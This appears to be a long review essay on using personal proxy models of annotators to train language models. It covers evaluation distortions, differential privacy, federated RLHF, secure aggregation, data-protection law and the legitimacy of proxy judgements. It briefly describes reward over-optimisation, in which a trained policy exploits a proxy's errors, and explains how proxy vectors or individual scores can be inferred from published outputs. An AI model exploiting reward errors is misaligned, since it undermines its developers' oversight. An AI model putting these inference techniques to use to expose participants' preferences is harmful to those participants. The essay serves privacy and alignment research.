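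Two models can be equally accurate and still give opposite results. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a proposal and 40 oppose it. One model gets ten supporters and ten opponents wrong, so its predicted approval is still 60%. Another gets 20 supporters and no opponents wrong, so its predicted approval is 40%. Both are right for 80 people, but the second wrongly predicts that most people oppose the proposal. The second model even scores higher on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of supporters and opponents predicted correctly, with 83% against 79%.

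Lequeu and colleagues compared several kinds of model on 14 consultations. Four of these, with almost 90,000 participants and more than a million votes in total, are new datasets from the platform Make.org. Besides balanced accuracy, the researchers measured three properties of the completed table:

- how often a proposal's approval rate stays within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the real votes
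- how far the predictions shift approval in the group where the shift is largest
- how well clusters of people who vote alike survive, on a scale where 100 means no change and 0 is what chance would produce

Balanced accuracy predicted all three measures poorly, explaining about 5% of the variation in the first and 13% to 14% in the other two. The most accurate model, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and proposals, ranked only fifth or sixth on these measures. A family of models that combines user vectors with a language model's representation of each proposal offered the best compromise, with slightly lower accuracy and much less distortion.

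No model did well by the researchers' standards. None kept 95% of approval rates within their intervals on any dataset. On the second measure, the best model still had an average shift of about 22 percentage points in the most affected group. The best score for preserving clusters was about 23 out of 100.

Some of these standards are hard to meet. At 50% approval, the interval extends about 10 points on either side after 100 votes but only 1 point after 10,000, so a three-point error passes in the first case and fails in the second. The interval is also a fair target only if the people who voted on a proposal resemble those who didn't. Otherwise, a model could fail even if it predicts the missing votes correctly. In a group with ten test votes, two errors in the same direction shift approval by 20 points.

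The models also fill each gap with a definite yes or no. This can exaggerate majorities, as it did in the digital twins' answers about the risky vaccine. Using probabilities instead could reduce the exaggeration, but would not help if a model systematically misjudges one group.

Collecting more votes from each person improved balanced accuracy and reduced the shifts within groups, but hardly changed the other two measures. A developer who selects personal proxies by their accuracy on held-out choices could therefore pick a set that misrepresents how the population is divided. To check for this, the developer would have to collect real votes from many participants on the same responses and compare the totals, overall and within groups, with the proxies' totals.

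### From choosing statements to training a model

None of these trials trained a general language model on feedback from personal proxies. Bakker and colleagues came closest when they trained the model that drafts the statements. In the second of two rounds of data collection, they used the personal predictions and an aggregation rule to choose which drafts participants saw. They then fine-tuned the drafting model on the drafts that participants rated highly for quality.

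The proxies thus had some influence on the training data of a shared model, but the researchers used people's ratings to choose which drafts to include. They deliberately ignored agreement when choosing because they wanted the examples to cover a range of positions. The resulting model only writes statements for groups whose opinions it has just received.

Success at choosing statements doesn't guarantee success at training, because choosing exploits the proxies' errors much less. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 drafts is on average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 12,500, the largest number that Coste and colleagues tried in their work on over-optimisation, is about 3.9 above it, and reinforcement learning can go further. In the Habermas Machine, people also vote on the drafts that the proxies favour, so they can reject one that scored highly by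 mistake, whereas a policy in training would learn from that mistake before anyone had seen it.

To test this directly, researchers would train one model on the combined judgements of personal proxies and another on pooled comparisons made by the people those proxies represent. The same people would then compare the two models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one. Their votes would show whether the proxies had improved on the aggregate annotator, and for which people.

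## Privacy

To train personal proxies, a developer has to know which choices came from the same person. It therefore can't remove all annotator identifiers before training, as it could if it pooled everyone's comparisons. The developer ends up with a record of what several hundred people prefer, and a model of each person that can predict their answers to questions they were never asked.

### What can leak

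The most obvious risk comes from the comparisons, which contain prompts as well as choices. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who was diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease two years ago and is thinking about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but very few people fit that description.

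A person's choices can reveal private information even when the prompts are harmless. Suppose that 60% of one political camp and 40% of the other prefer direct answers, and that the camps differ by the same amount on many unrelated questions, none of which mentions politics. Someone who sees one of a person's choices can guess their camp correctly 60% of the time. With 25 choices the guess is right about 85% of the time, and with 100 choices about 98%, provided that the choices are independent within each camp.

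A user vector is much smaller than the comparisons it was learned from, but it can reveal more, because anyone who also has the shared part of the model can write two responses about abortion or religion and compute which one the person would probably prefer. The prediction may be wrong, since the person may never have judged anything similar, but a wrong guess about someone's religion can also harm them.

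Publishing a proxy's answers can reveal its vector even if the vector itself is hidden. In the design with shared features, a predicted probability p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p/(1 − p)), and that gap is a weighted sum of known feature differences. With six features, an observer can therefore solve for all six weights using the probabilities for six suitably different pairs. An observer who sees only votes needs more of them and can only estimate the weights. This conflicts with part of the system's appeal, which is that people can inspect how it reached a result. Participants can safely see their own proxy's votes, but publishing everyone's votes would let observers estimate everyone's vectors.

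The trained system is the hardest to keep from outsiders because it is meant for them to use. Cho and Sun cite earlier work in which attackers extracted training examples from language models or inferred whether a particular person's data had been used (membership inference). One person among 500 has less influence on a shared model than on her own proxy, but every user can access the shared model.

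How much a proxy can leak about someone depends on how much it has learned about her. Eldagla and colleagues found that people's own weights predicted their hidden choices no better than a stranger's did. This result is bad for fidelity but good for privacy, because an attacker who knew some of a person's choices would have had trouble identifying her weights by checking which set best fitted those choices. Twins built from two-hour interviews predict people much better and would make such matching easier.

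### Why totals are not safe, and what differential privacy guarantees

Publishing only combined results can still reveal how an individual's proxy judged a response. Suppose that 499 proxies give a response an average score of 0.6000, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the average rises to 0.6008 when one more person's proxy is added. The total has risen from 299.4 to 300.4, so the new proxy gave the response a score of 1.

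Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on one part of the data. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in that part, and for any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ.

The procedure must involve chance, which the developer usually introduces by adding random noise. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The second number, δ, allows for a small probability that the limit fails, and is often set to about one in 100,000.

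Differential privacy is item-level if the two datasets differ in a single comparison, and user-level if they can differ in everything that one person contributed. The distinction hardly matters when each person answers one question, but a proxy requires dozens of answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that item-level guarantees weaken as a person contributes more. In the worst case, 50 comparisons protected at ε = 1 each leave the person with a combined ε of 50, which is practically no protection.

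The limit also determines how sure an attacker can become of a participant's preferences. Suppose an outsider thinks a participant is equally likely to prefer direct or cautious answers. If δ is zero and ε is 1, no published result can make the outsider more than e/(1 + e), or 73%, sure of either. With an ε of 3 this ceiling is 95%, and with an ε of 8 it is 99.97%. These are worst cases, and real attacks may not come close to them, but a large ε guarantees little privacy.

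### A vote with deliberate errors

The oldest way to get such a guarantee is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person's device reports their true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1 the report is true 73% of the time, and each person can plausibly deny the answer their device reported.

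The developer can still estimate the group's preference. If 60% of people prefer the direct answer about the sore knee, the share of reports in its favour is

0.731 × 0.6 + 0.269 × 0.4 = 0.546.

Subtracting 0.269 from the reported share and dividing by 0.462, the difference between the two probabilities, recovers the 60%. The division also magnifies chance variation. With 100 honest answers, the estimate's typical error is 4.9 percentage points. With 100 randomised answers it is 10.8 points, which is too large to be confident that a majority prefers the direct answer. Matching the precision of the honest answers takes about 4.8 times as many people.

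| ε for each answer | Probability of a true report | People needed to match 100 honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% | About 100 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 123 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 484 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | About 4.2 million |

In the last row, one person answers 100 questions with a total ε of 1. Zhang and colleagues derive the method's user-level form by dividing ε equally among a person's m answers, so each answer gets an ε of 0.01. Each answer is then reported truthfully with a probability of 0.5025, barely better than a coin toss.

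Under randomised response, collecting more answers from the same people makes a reward model worse, though it would normally improve it. Zhang and colleagues' error bound grows with the square root of the number of answers per person, so quadrupling that number doubles the bound. A proxy that submits thousands of separately randomised judgements would be useless long before the end of training.

### Protecting the training instead of each answer

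The alternative is to add the noise once, while training a model, and then use the model as often as needed. This works because anything computed from a private result, without going back to the data, is as private as that result. This property is called post-processing.

Cho and Sun build their method on this property. They train a reward model with differential privacy and use it to rank responses written by the starting model, which has never been trained on the protected comparisons. The privacy guarantee stays the same however many responses the reward model ranks. Adding noise directly to the policy's training instead risks producing a model that writes worse than the starting model. Noise in the reward model can lead to a bad choice among responses, but the responses still come from the starting model, which the noise does not affect.

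They prove that privacy adds a separate term to the usual error from limited data, and that the resulting loss in quality shrinks as the dataset grows but doesn't disappear. In tests with a small Gemma model and a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, their method did better than earlier private methods at every level of ε they tried. Their guarantee covers the whole record, including prompts like the one about Parkinson's disease, but only one record at a time, so a participant with 50 comparisons still faces the problem of adding up 50 guarantees.

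Zhang and colleagues protect all of a person's choices together, but treat the prompts and responses as public. That is reasonable when a developer writes the prompts and less so when participants bring their own questions. Their method works on gradients, the directions in which each person's comparisons would move the model:

1. The developer draws a random batch of people and computes one average gradient for each of them.
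2. A noisy test checks whether most of these averages lie close together. If they don't, training stops.
3. The developer drops people whose gradients lie far from the others'.
4. The developer averages the rest, adds noise and updates the model.

A person's average gradient varies less when it includes more comparisons, so people with the same preferences have more similar gradients. The noise only has to be large enough to hide these smaller differences, so the error bound falls as people give more answers, whereas with randomised response it rises.

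But the second and third steps are a serious problem when people disagree. The rule always drops anyone whose gradient lies near fewer than half of the others. Suppose 90% of people form one tight cluster and 10% form another far away. Ignoring the noise in the test, the batch passes and the 10% have no influence. If the split is 60 to 40, the batch fails the test and training stops. A developer could widen the distance that counts as close until both clusters fit, but would then have to add more noise. The method's mathematics assumes that one set of weights describes everybody, so the method protects people's contributions to the aggregate annotator but not their differences from it.

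In the experiments, stronger privacy lowered the quality of the trained model. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 users, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the starting model. The trained model won 63% of the time at ε = 8 but only 39% at the stricter ε = 3, so training on the feedback had made it worse. The other private methods also won less than half the time at ε = 3.

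The users in this test may have been easier to protect than real people. Another team divided human comparisons of Reddit summaries by annotator and found only 53 annotators. If Zhang and colleagues used the same comparisons, most of their 1,800 users must be artificial, each made from a portion of the data. Users created at random from the same pool would have similar average preferences, which the method needs.

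Zhang and colleagues also calculated how the noise changes with the number of comparisons per person when the total is fixed. At ε = 3, the noise was 0.14 with 5 comparisons per person and 0.46 with 50. Asking many people a few questions each therefore protects them with less noise, but a developer who wants faithful proxies has to ask each person dozens.

### A faithful proxy cannot be private in this sense

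The conflict goes beyond the number of questions. User-level differential privacy requires that replacing one participant's data with someone else's only slightly change the probability of any published result, but a good proxy for that participant has to change when her data are replaced.

To see how severe this is, take a participant and her exact opposite, who disagrees with her on every question in a test with an odd number of questions. Let p be the probability that a published proxy agrees with its person on more than half of the questions, and suppose the method works equally well for both people. If the opposite's data had been used, the proxy would side with the participant with probability 1 − p. With δ at zero, differential privacy then requires

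p ≤ e^ε(1 − p), so p ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, a published proxy therefore has at most a 73% chance of resembling the participant more than it resembles the person most unlike her. Better features or more comparisons can't raise this limit.

However, the guarantee can cover the aggregate while the proxies stay secret. If each of 500 proxies scores a response between 0 and 1, replacing one proxy changes the average by at most 0.002. Adding random noise of typically about 0.003 is then enough for ε = 1 and has little effect on which response wins.

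If the developer publishes 10,000 such averages, however, and splits ε equally among them, the noise on each has a typical size of 28, on a scale from 0 to 1. More careful accounting, with a small δ, reduces this to roughly the width of the scale, which still hides the differences between responses. The developer would do better to train one reward model on the proxies' combined judgements, with user-level privacy, and reuse only that model, as Cho and Sun reuse only theirs.

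In most of the designs described earlier, everyone's comparisons also helped train the shared features, so replacing one person slightly changes all 500 proxies. The calculation assumes that only one proxy changes, which is true if the features come from a separate group of people and stay fixed afterwards. The members of that group then need their own protection, although each has contributed only a few comparisons.

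Privacy also limits the choice of aggregation rule. If a response's score is the lowest rating any proxy gives it, one person can change the score from 1 to 0, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that change. The rule that gives a lone dissenter the most power is therefore the hardest to keep private. Averages over small groups also need more noise. To check how well a system serves ten participants who speak the same minority language, a developer has to add noise of about 0.14 to their average score, 50 times as much as for the whole panel of 500.

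### Leaving the data on people's devices

Federated learning limits what the developer sees in the first place. People's data stay on their phones or computers, which train copies of a model, and a server merges the copies. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, apply this to preference data. Their basic method, FedBis, trains a selector, a language model that reads a prompt with two responses and outputs "A" or "B":

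1. Each device stores its owner's prompts, pairs of responses and choices.
2. The server sends the current selector to a few randomly chosen devices.
3. Each of these devices trains the selector on its own data for 30 steps and returns the changed parameters. It uses every pair in both orders, so that the selector doesn't learn to favour whichever response comes first.
4. The server averages the returned versions and starts the next round. The experiments ran for 500 rounds.
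5. A language model on the server then writes pairs of responses, the finished selector picks the better one in each pair, and the server trains the language model on these choices.

Wu and colleagues use a selector instead of an ordinary reward model because it takes less memory to train, which matters on a phone. To save more memory, the devices can train and return only a small adapter.

The last step resembles training on proxies' judgements, but uses one selector for all 100 people. The averaging in step 4 merges the preferences of the sixty who want the direct answer with those of the forty who want the cautious one. FedBis produces the aggregate annotator without collecting the comparisons.

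The second method, FedBiscuit, keeps some of the differences by training three or five selectors. After a warm-up, every device tests all of them on some of its owner's choices and reports how well each one did. The server assigns each device to the selector that did best, but keeps the groups equal in size by moving surplus devices to their next-best selector. Each group then continues to train its own selector. At the end, the selectors decide each pair by majority vote.

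With five selectors and 100 people, each group has 20 members. In the ideal case, three groups favour the direct answer and two favour the cautious one, so the direct answer wins every time by three votes to two. A minority of eight would not get its own selector, because the twelve other members of its group would outweigh it in the averaging. The server can see the disagreement between groups, but the policy learns only the majority's label.

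Neither FedBis nor FedBiscuit is consistently better. For summaries of Reddit posts, Wu and colleagues treated each of the 53 annotators as a separate device and had a language model compare a Gemma model's summaries with human ones. The Gemma model won 67% of these comparisons before training. With the smallest selector, FedBis raised this to 87% and FedBiscuit, using three selectors, raised it to 78%. With a larger selector, FedBis reached 77% and FedBiscuit 84%. Wu and colleagues attribute FedBis's good results on this task to the annotators having met from time to time to agree on standards, which left less disagreement to preserve.

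The second test, on answering questions, used 200 simulated devices that did not correspond to individual people. The researchers distributed Reddit questions from 18 subject areas unevenly among the devices and treated the answer with more likes as preferred. Training raised Gemma's win rate against GPT-4 from 2.4% to at most 4.6%, and Llama 2's from 4.8% to at most 5.6%. The main comparisons are with untrained models and other federated methods, so the results don't show how much quality a developer loses by leaving the data on people's devices.

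Wu and colleagues also don't show that the devices keep people's preferences secret. After 30 training steps on one person's choices, a selector is in effect a rough personal proxy, and the device sends it to the server. In the test with 53 annotators, each person's device would have sent about 47 versions over the 500 rounds. FedBiscuit also reveals to the server which group each person fits best. The raw text stays on the device, but Wu and colleagues do not add noise or prove any limit on what the server can infer from the parameters.

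### Hiding the inputs from everyone

Secure aggregation closes part of this gap by letting a server learn the sum of many contributions without seeing any of them. Suppose three devices want to add up the numbers 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. Each pair of devices first agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its contribution and the other subtracts. If the secrets are 7 for the first and second devices, −3 for the first and third, and 4 for the second and third, the devices send

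0.2 + 7 − 3 = 4.2

−0.1 − 7 + 4 = −3.1

0.5 + 3 − 4 = −0.5.

The three messages reveal nothing useful individually, but they add up to 0.6, the correct total. (Real systems use very large random numbers that wrap around, so that a message's size gives nothing away.)

Secure aggregation would suit personal proxies quite well. Each device could keep its owner's vector, score the responses it receives, and send a masked score. The server would see only the sum, which is enough to compute an average or a Borda count. A median or a proportional rule requires more than a sum, so it would be harder to compute this way. The masks also don't prevent the attack that compares the averages of 499 and 500 proxies, because that attack uses only correct totals. Secure aggregation therefore has to be combined with differential privacy, which limits what the total reveals.

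Vitalik Buterin's proposal for AI stewards uses a wider range of such tools. Buterin published it on X in February 2026, according to *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026). It concerns decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members vote on decisions using digital tokens. Few members vote, and many hand their votes to large token holders. Buterin wants each member to have a personal model, trained on their past messages and stated values, that votes on thousands of routine decisions and refers the important ones to the member.

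He separates two kinds of secrecy. The first concerns content, meaning the private data that a model reads. To protect it, he suggests two technologies:

- **Secure multi-party computation.** Several computers each hold a scrambled part of the data and calculate a result together without any of them seeing the whole. *Encrypted Large Model Inference (2025)* notes that the protocols are often complex. A related technique, homomorphic encryption, computes directly on encrypted data but can be very slow.
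- **Trusted execution environments.** These are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype for private conversations with a language model in the cloud. The user's computer creates a fresh key for each session, agrees on a shared secret with the sealed area, and goes through an attestation step, in which the hardware proves what it is running.

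Sealed hardware is the more practical choice for a proxy based on a large language model, but users must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. *Vitalik Buterin Outlines How AI Could Strengthen Decentralized Governance* reports that Buterin also wants more use of garbled circuits, a purely cryptographic method that lets two parties compute a result from their combined inputs without revealing those inputs to each other.

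Proxies can protect the material they judge as well as the data of the people they represent. Buterin wants personal models to judge confidential matters, such as job applications or legal disputes, and return only a verdict, so that the people they represent never see the documents. Similarly, a developer could have proxies judge responses to real users' private questions, which it could not show to hundreds of participants. But participants could not then check whether their proxies had judged those responses as they would have.

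The second kind of secrecy is anonymity. Buterin suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A member could prove that they are entitled to vote and haven't voted before, without showing who they are or how they voted. This is meant to protect members from bribery and pressure, and to stop small voters from copying large ones.

For anonymity to prevent bribery, participants must also be unable to prove how their proxies judged responses, which conflicts with the openness of personal proxies. A participant who can get a record of her proxy's judgements can show it to someone who pays her for them. A company might well pay people whose proxies favour its products in a chatbot's answers. Voting systems prevent this by denying voters any convincing proof of how they voted. A developer of proxies would have to decide whether bribery is likely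 enough to justify withholding the record from participants who want to contest a misjudgement.

### Data protection law

Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and companies often rely on another, their legitimate interests. The California Consumer Privacy Act mostly gives people rights to opt out. Wu and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write that both laws prohibit training on people's private data without their explicit consent.

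Both laws cover inferred preferences. The GDPR applies to any information about an identifiable person, and its definition of profiling includes analysing or predicting someone's "personal preferences". California's definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, attitudes or behaviour. A user vector is therefore personal data even though no participant typed it in, and it remains personal data if the developer replaces the participant's name with a pseudonym but can still link the two.

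Stricter rules apply to data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rules also protect data from which such facts can be inferred. A developer who never asks about politics could still fall under the rules if the proxies reveal participants' political opinions. For a panel of willing participants, explicit consent is probably the simplest solution, but it has to cover the inferences as well as the comparisons.

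The GDPR also gives people rights to see, correct and delete data about them. Most participants would learn little from seeing a list of six unnamed weights, and it isn't clear what correcting one would involve. Deleting the weights is easy, but by then the proxy's judgements may already have influenced a shared model. EU regulators want to assess case by case whether such a model still contains personal data. A developer who trained it with user-level differential privacy could at least calculate a limit on how much any one participant's data can have changed it.

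## Whether a proxy's judgement can stand for the person

A participant can consent to the use of her data without agreeing that a model's judgement should count as hers. Whether the model's judgement should count as hers depends on why developers want annotators' judgements. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes three roles annotators can have. They can extend the designers' own judgements to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or exercise authority over how the system behaves.

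### What the judgement is for

OpenAI's InstructGPT team used its annotators to apply the team's own judgement. The researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Personal proxies are an indirect way to do this. A developer that wants its own judgement applied to a million responses should model its own staff and treat an annotator's disagreement as error.

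Annotators who supply evidence may report on facts, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or on a community's standards, such as whether people find a song's lyrics offensive. A proxy adds little on facts because it draws only on its person's past answers and what its language model contains, so a developer who wants the right dose should ask a pharmacist. For community standards, population fidelity is enough, because the proxies serve as a poll.

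Annotators' authority depends on who they are rather than on whether they are right. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* gives the example of whether a chatbot should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but whether to refuse is a question of democratic legitimacy. A lone annotator has no standing to decide that question, but a group can gain some standing if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions.

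A developer that overrules its annotators, or removes those who disagree with it, keeps the authority for itself. If it still holds the panel responsible when the system causes harm, it is doing what the paper calls "responsibility laundering". Proxies make this easier because the developer also chooses their language model, features and rule for abstaining, and any of these choices can change the result while the participants stay the same.

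Jury learning, a 2022 method for classifying toxic comments, is an early case. It models every annotator in a dataset and lets the operator choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* counts it as a use of authority because its inventors justify it by asking who should decide. But the operator makes that choice, and the method as described does not require the annotators to agree that models may serve in their place.

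### Predicting a choice and making one

Medical ethicists have a similar dispute about patients who can no longer decide for themselves. Relatives usually have to guess what the patient would have wanted, and a review cited in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) found that they guess wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends an alternative, a digital twin built from the patient's own writing and records. Another team's prototype, which used somewhat different methods, was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives.

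Funer and Hempeler rank even a highly accurate prediction below an advance directive, a document in which patients state beforehand which treatments they want. A directive is better evidence because it records a preference the patient actually formed. They also give a reason that would apply even to a perfect prediction, quoting the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing a directive is an act of deciding, much like voting, and an official who could predict a citizen's vote with certainty would still have no right to cast it for her.

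How much this matters depends on what autonomy is. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, which reports a survey of German doctors, contrasts autonomy as sovereignty with autonomy as authenticity. On the first view, people have to weigh the options and decide for themselves, so prediction can't help. On the second, a decision only has to fit the person's preferences, so a good prediction may be enough.

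According to Earp and colleagues' original proposal, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, some critics require the prediction to rest on information that the person would consider relevant to her preferences, or at least not reject. Proxy annotators could fail to meet this condition even when they are right. For example, a proxy might approve a joke about religion because other people who like short answers mostly approved it. The participant might have approved the joke too, but still object to that way of predicting her verdict.

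Earp and colleagues reply to most objections by comparing the predictor with relatives' guesses instead of requiring certainty. This reply is weaker for proxy annotators, because the participants are conscious and a developer can ask them. Participants can't read 10,000 responses, which justifies predicting most of their judgements, but it doesn't justify excluding them from the decision to rely on those predictions.

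Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from their commentators that would suit proxies well. The predictor drafts the advance directive, and the person edits and approves it while she still can. A developer could similarly show a participant a random sample of her proxy's judgements, let her correct them, and ask her to authorise the proxy for certain topics and a limited time. The authorisation would be her own act, though the proxy's later judgements would not be. But a sample gives limited assurance. If she finds no mistakes in 50 judgements, the proxy could still be wrong about 6% of the time, or 600 times in 10,000 judgements.

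### Correcting and withdrawing

An authorisation is worth little if the participant can't revise it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that users should have the right to see, correct and delete what a system has learned about their preferences, and to opt out.

People may rarely use such rights. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents take part in discussions for their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can then join new discussions without asking. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent wrote, and a weekly email shows them a recent contribution that seems likely to misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight revised one.

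The other users may have been satisfied, but there is some reason to doubt it. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than those written after an interview on the topic (0.65). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough, since only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people interviewed may have had more distinctive views. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that users who say nothing approve.

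Corrections on Low and colleagues' platform changed an agent's later contributions but not its earlier ones on similar topics. This would be a bigger problem in training, because deleting a proxy doesn't undo its effect on the policy. A developer could hold each batch of judgements for a week so that participants can object, and periodically retrain without the judgements of proxies whose participants have left. The developer would also need to ask why someone is making a correction, which the platform doesn't do. Past judgements need correcting too if the proxy was wrong, but not if they were right when made and the participant has since changed her mind.

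### Objections from democratic theory

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue more broadly against automating participation. They concede that AI agents could represent people more faithfully than politicians do, and that the experiment is worth running. But they object that automating participation, even with accurate agents, would lose much of what makes democracy valuable.

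Part of that value comes from participating, and nobody develops civic virtue by delegating politics to a machine. Defenders of delegation answer that people have limited attention and that democracies already depend on intermediaries. Gudiño-Rosero adds that parties make voters choose between bundles of policies, whereas a personal agent could express a view on each policy separately. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) presents delegation to an AI agent as a way to increase human agency, as long as the owner stays in control.

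For chatbot training, the defenders of proxies have the better argument. Hardly anyone takes part now, and InstructGPT's few dozen contractors were not representative of any public. But almost any reform would improve on this. A developer could also pay a representative panel of 500 people to judge a few hundred responses each, then train an ordinary reward model on the results. The panel members would make their own judgements, but the reward model would still pool them, as current ones do.

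Lazar and Manuali also object that proxies treat preferences as fixed. Asking people again from time to time would help, but Lazar and Manuali think it misses the main point, that people change their views by dealing with others who disagree. Groups that used the Habermas Machine did become less divided. A developer could therefore have participants discuss contested prompts first and fit the proxies to their choices afterwards. The proxies would then reflect that discussion, but not any later ones.

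People who lose a majority vote can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. When proxies vote, an open aggregation rule lets the losers recount the votes, but not check that the proxies voted as the participants would have. Errors that fall mostly on one side can reverse a majority, as with the predicted votes on consultation platforms. The developer could promise in advance to ask the participants themselves whenever the proxies' known error rate could have changed the winner.

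Lazar and Manuali are much less concerned about this when the subject is chatbots' conversational norms rather than the power of the state, and they see little harm in experiments there. That seems right for tone and length, but it is less convincing for refusals on political subjects, where one company's rule applies to everyone who asks.

### Quick choices and considered ones

Someone comparing two responses may spend only a minute on them. A student might pick the answer that solves her homework over one that gives a hint, even though she would say, if asked, that she wants a tutor who makes her think. A proxy fitted to her choices will reward full solutions.

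Political theorists distinguish a delegate, who acts as the constituents would, from a trustee, who follows his or her own view of what is best. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) applies this distinction to AI representatives. A trustee proxy might favour the hint, but its view of what is best for the student would come from its language model and its developer, so it would present the designers' judgement as hers.

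She can settle the conflict herself if the developer shows her several of her choices next to her stated aim and asks whether the proxy should follow the choices or the aim for homework. On Funer and Hempeler's argument, her deliberate decision outranks anything inferred from her clicks. This ranking matters most when proxies exercise authority. If a developer only wants evidence of which answers users will enjoy, the clicks may be the better data.

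Considered answers are also flawed, because people shape them to make a good impression. Earp and colleagues note that patients planning their care may overstate family or religious values and understate their wish for freedom. Preferences also differ in how long they last. Gârbacea regards taste in communication style as fairly stable, but willingness to take risks as something that rightly changes with the situation. She also warns that a system that satisfies people's current preferences too well can remove the friction that makes them reconsider. This is another reason a participant's authorisation should expire.

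### Which questions need a common answer

Gârbacea would avoid many of these problems by not aggregating preferences. She argues that models should learn each person's preferences, because training on everyone's preferences together serves an average user who may not exist. In her view, this would benefit people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. As evidence she cites improvements of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. But LaMP's tasks, such as predicting a user's product ratings or writing headlines in an author's style, don't measure whether people are better served. The gains from personal comparisons may also be much smaller, since Eldagla and colleagues found none.

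Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalisation" in answer to the objection that nobody could audit or regulate a system that behaves differently for every user. Models may adapt in ways that mainly affect the user, such as tone and level of detail, but accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everybody. They may adapt on value-laden topics only with safeguards.

Someone still has to draw these boundaries. A user who asks for jokes about a religious group may keep them private or post them where members of the group will see them. Gârbacea wants the limits to be set through a transparent process of deliberation that is open to challenge. So even a fully personalised system needs some collective decisions, and a panel of proxies would be most useful in making them.

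| Question | Who should settle it | What a panel of proxies could add |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and level of detail | The user (Gârbacea) or the company (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*) | A starting point for new users |
| The correct dose of a medicine | People with the relevant expertise | Very little |
| Whether a song's words are offensive | The community whose standards apply | An estimate of opinion |
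| Whether to refuse a political question | A representative group | Votes, if the participants have authorised them |

New users have no history, so even a system that adapts to everyone needs default behaviour. If people can easily change the default, a bad one harms them less than a bad refusal. For the question about the sore knee, the developer could start with the mixed answer, which nobody in the example ranks last, and let users ask for something blunter or more careful.

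People who disagree with a refusal have no such way out, so the case for having actual people decide is strongest for refusals. Refusals also need fewer decisions, because a few dozen rules can cover a very large number of responses. The argument that people have too little attention to decide for themselves is therefore weakest for refusals, where authority matters most. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes collective constitutional AI, in which a representative body chooses the principles and a language model applies them. Proxies could help apply them by judging borderline responses under rules that the participants had voted on themselves.
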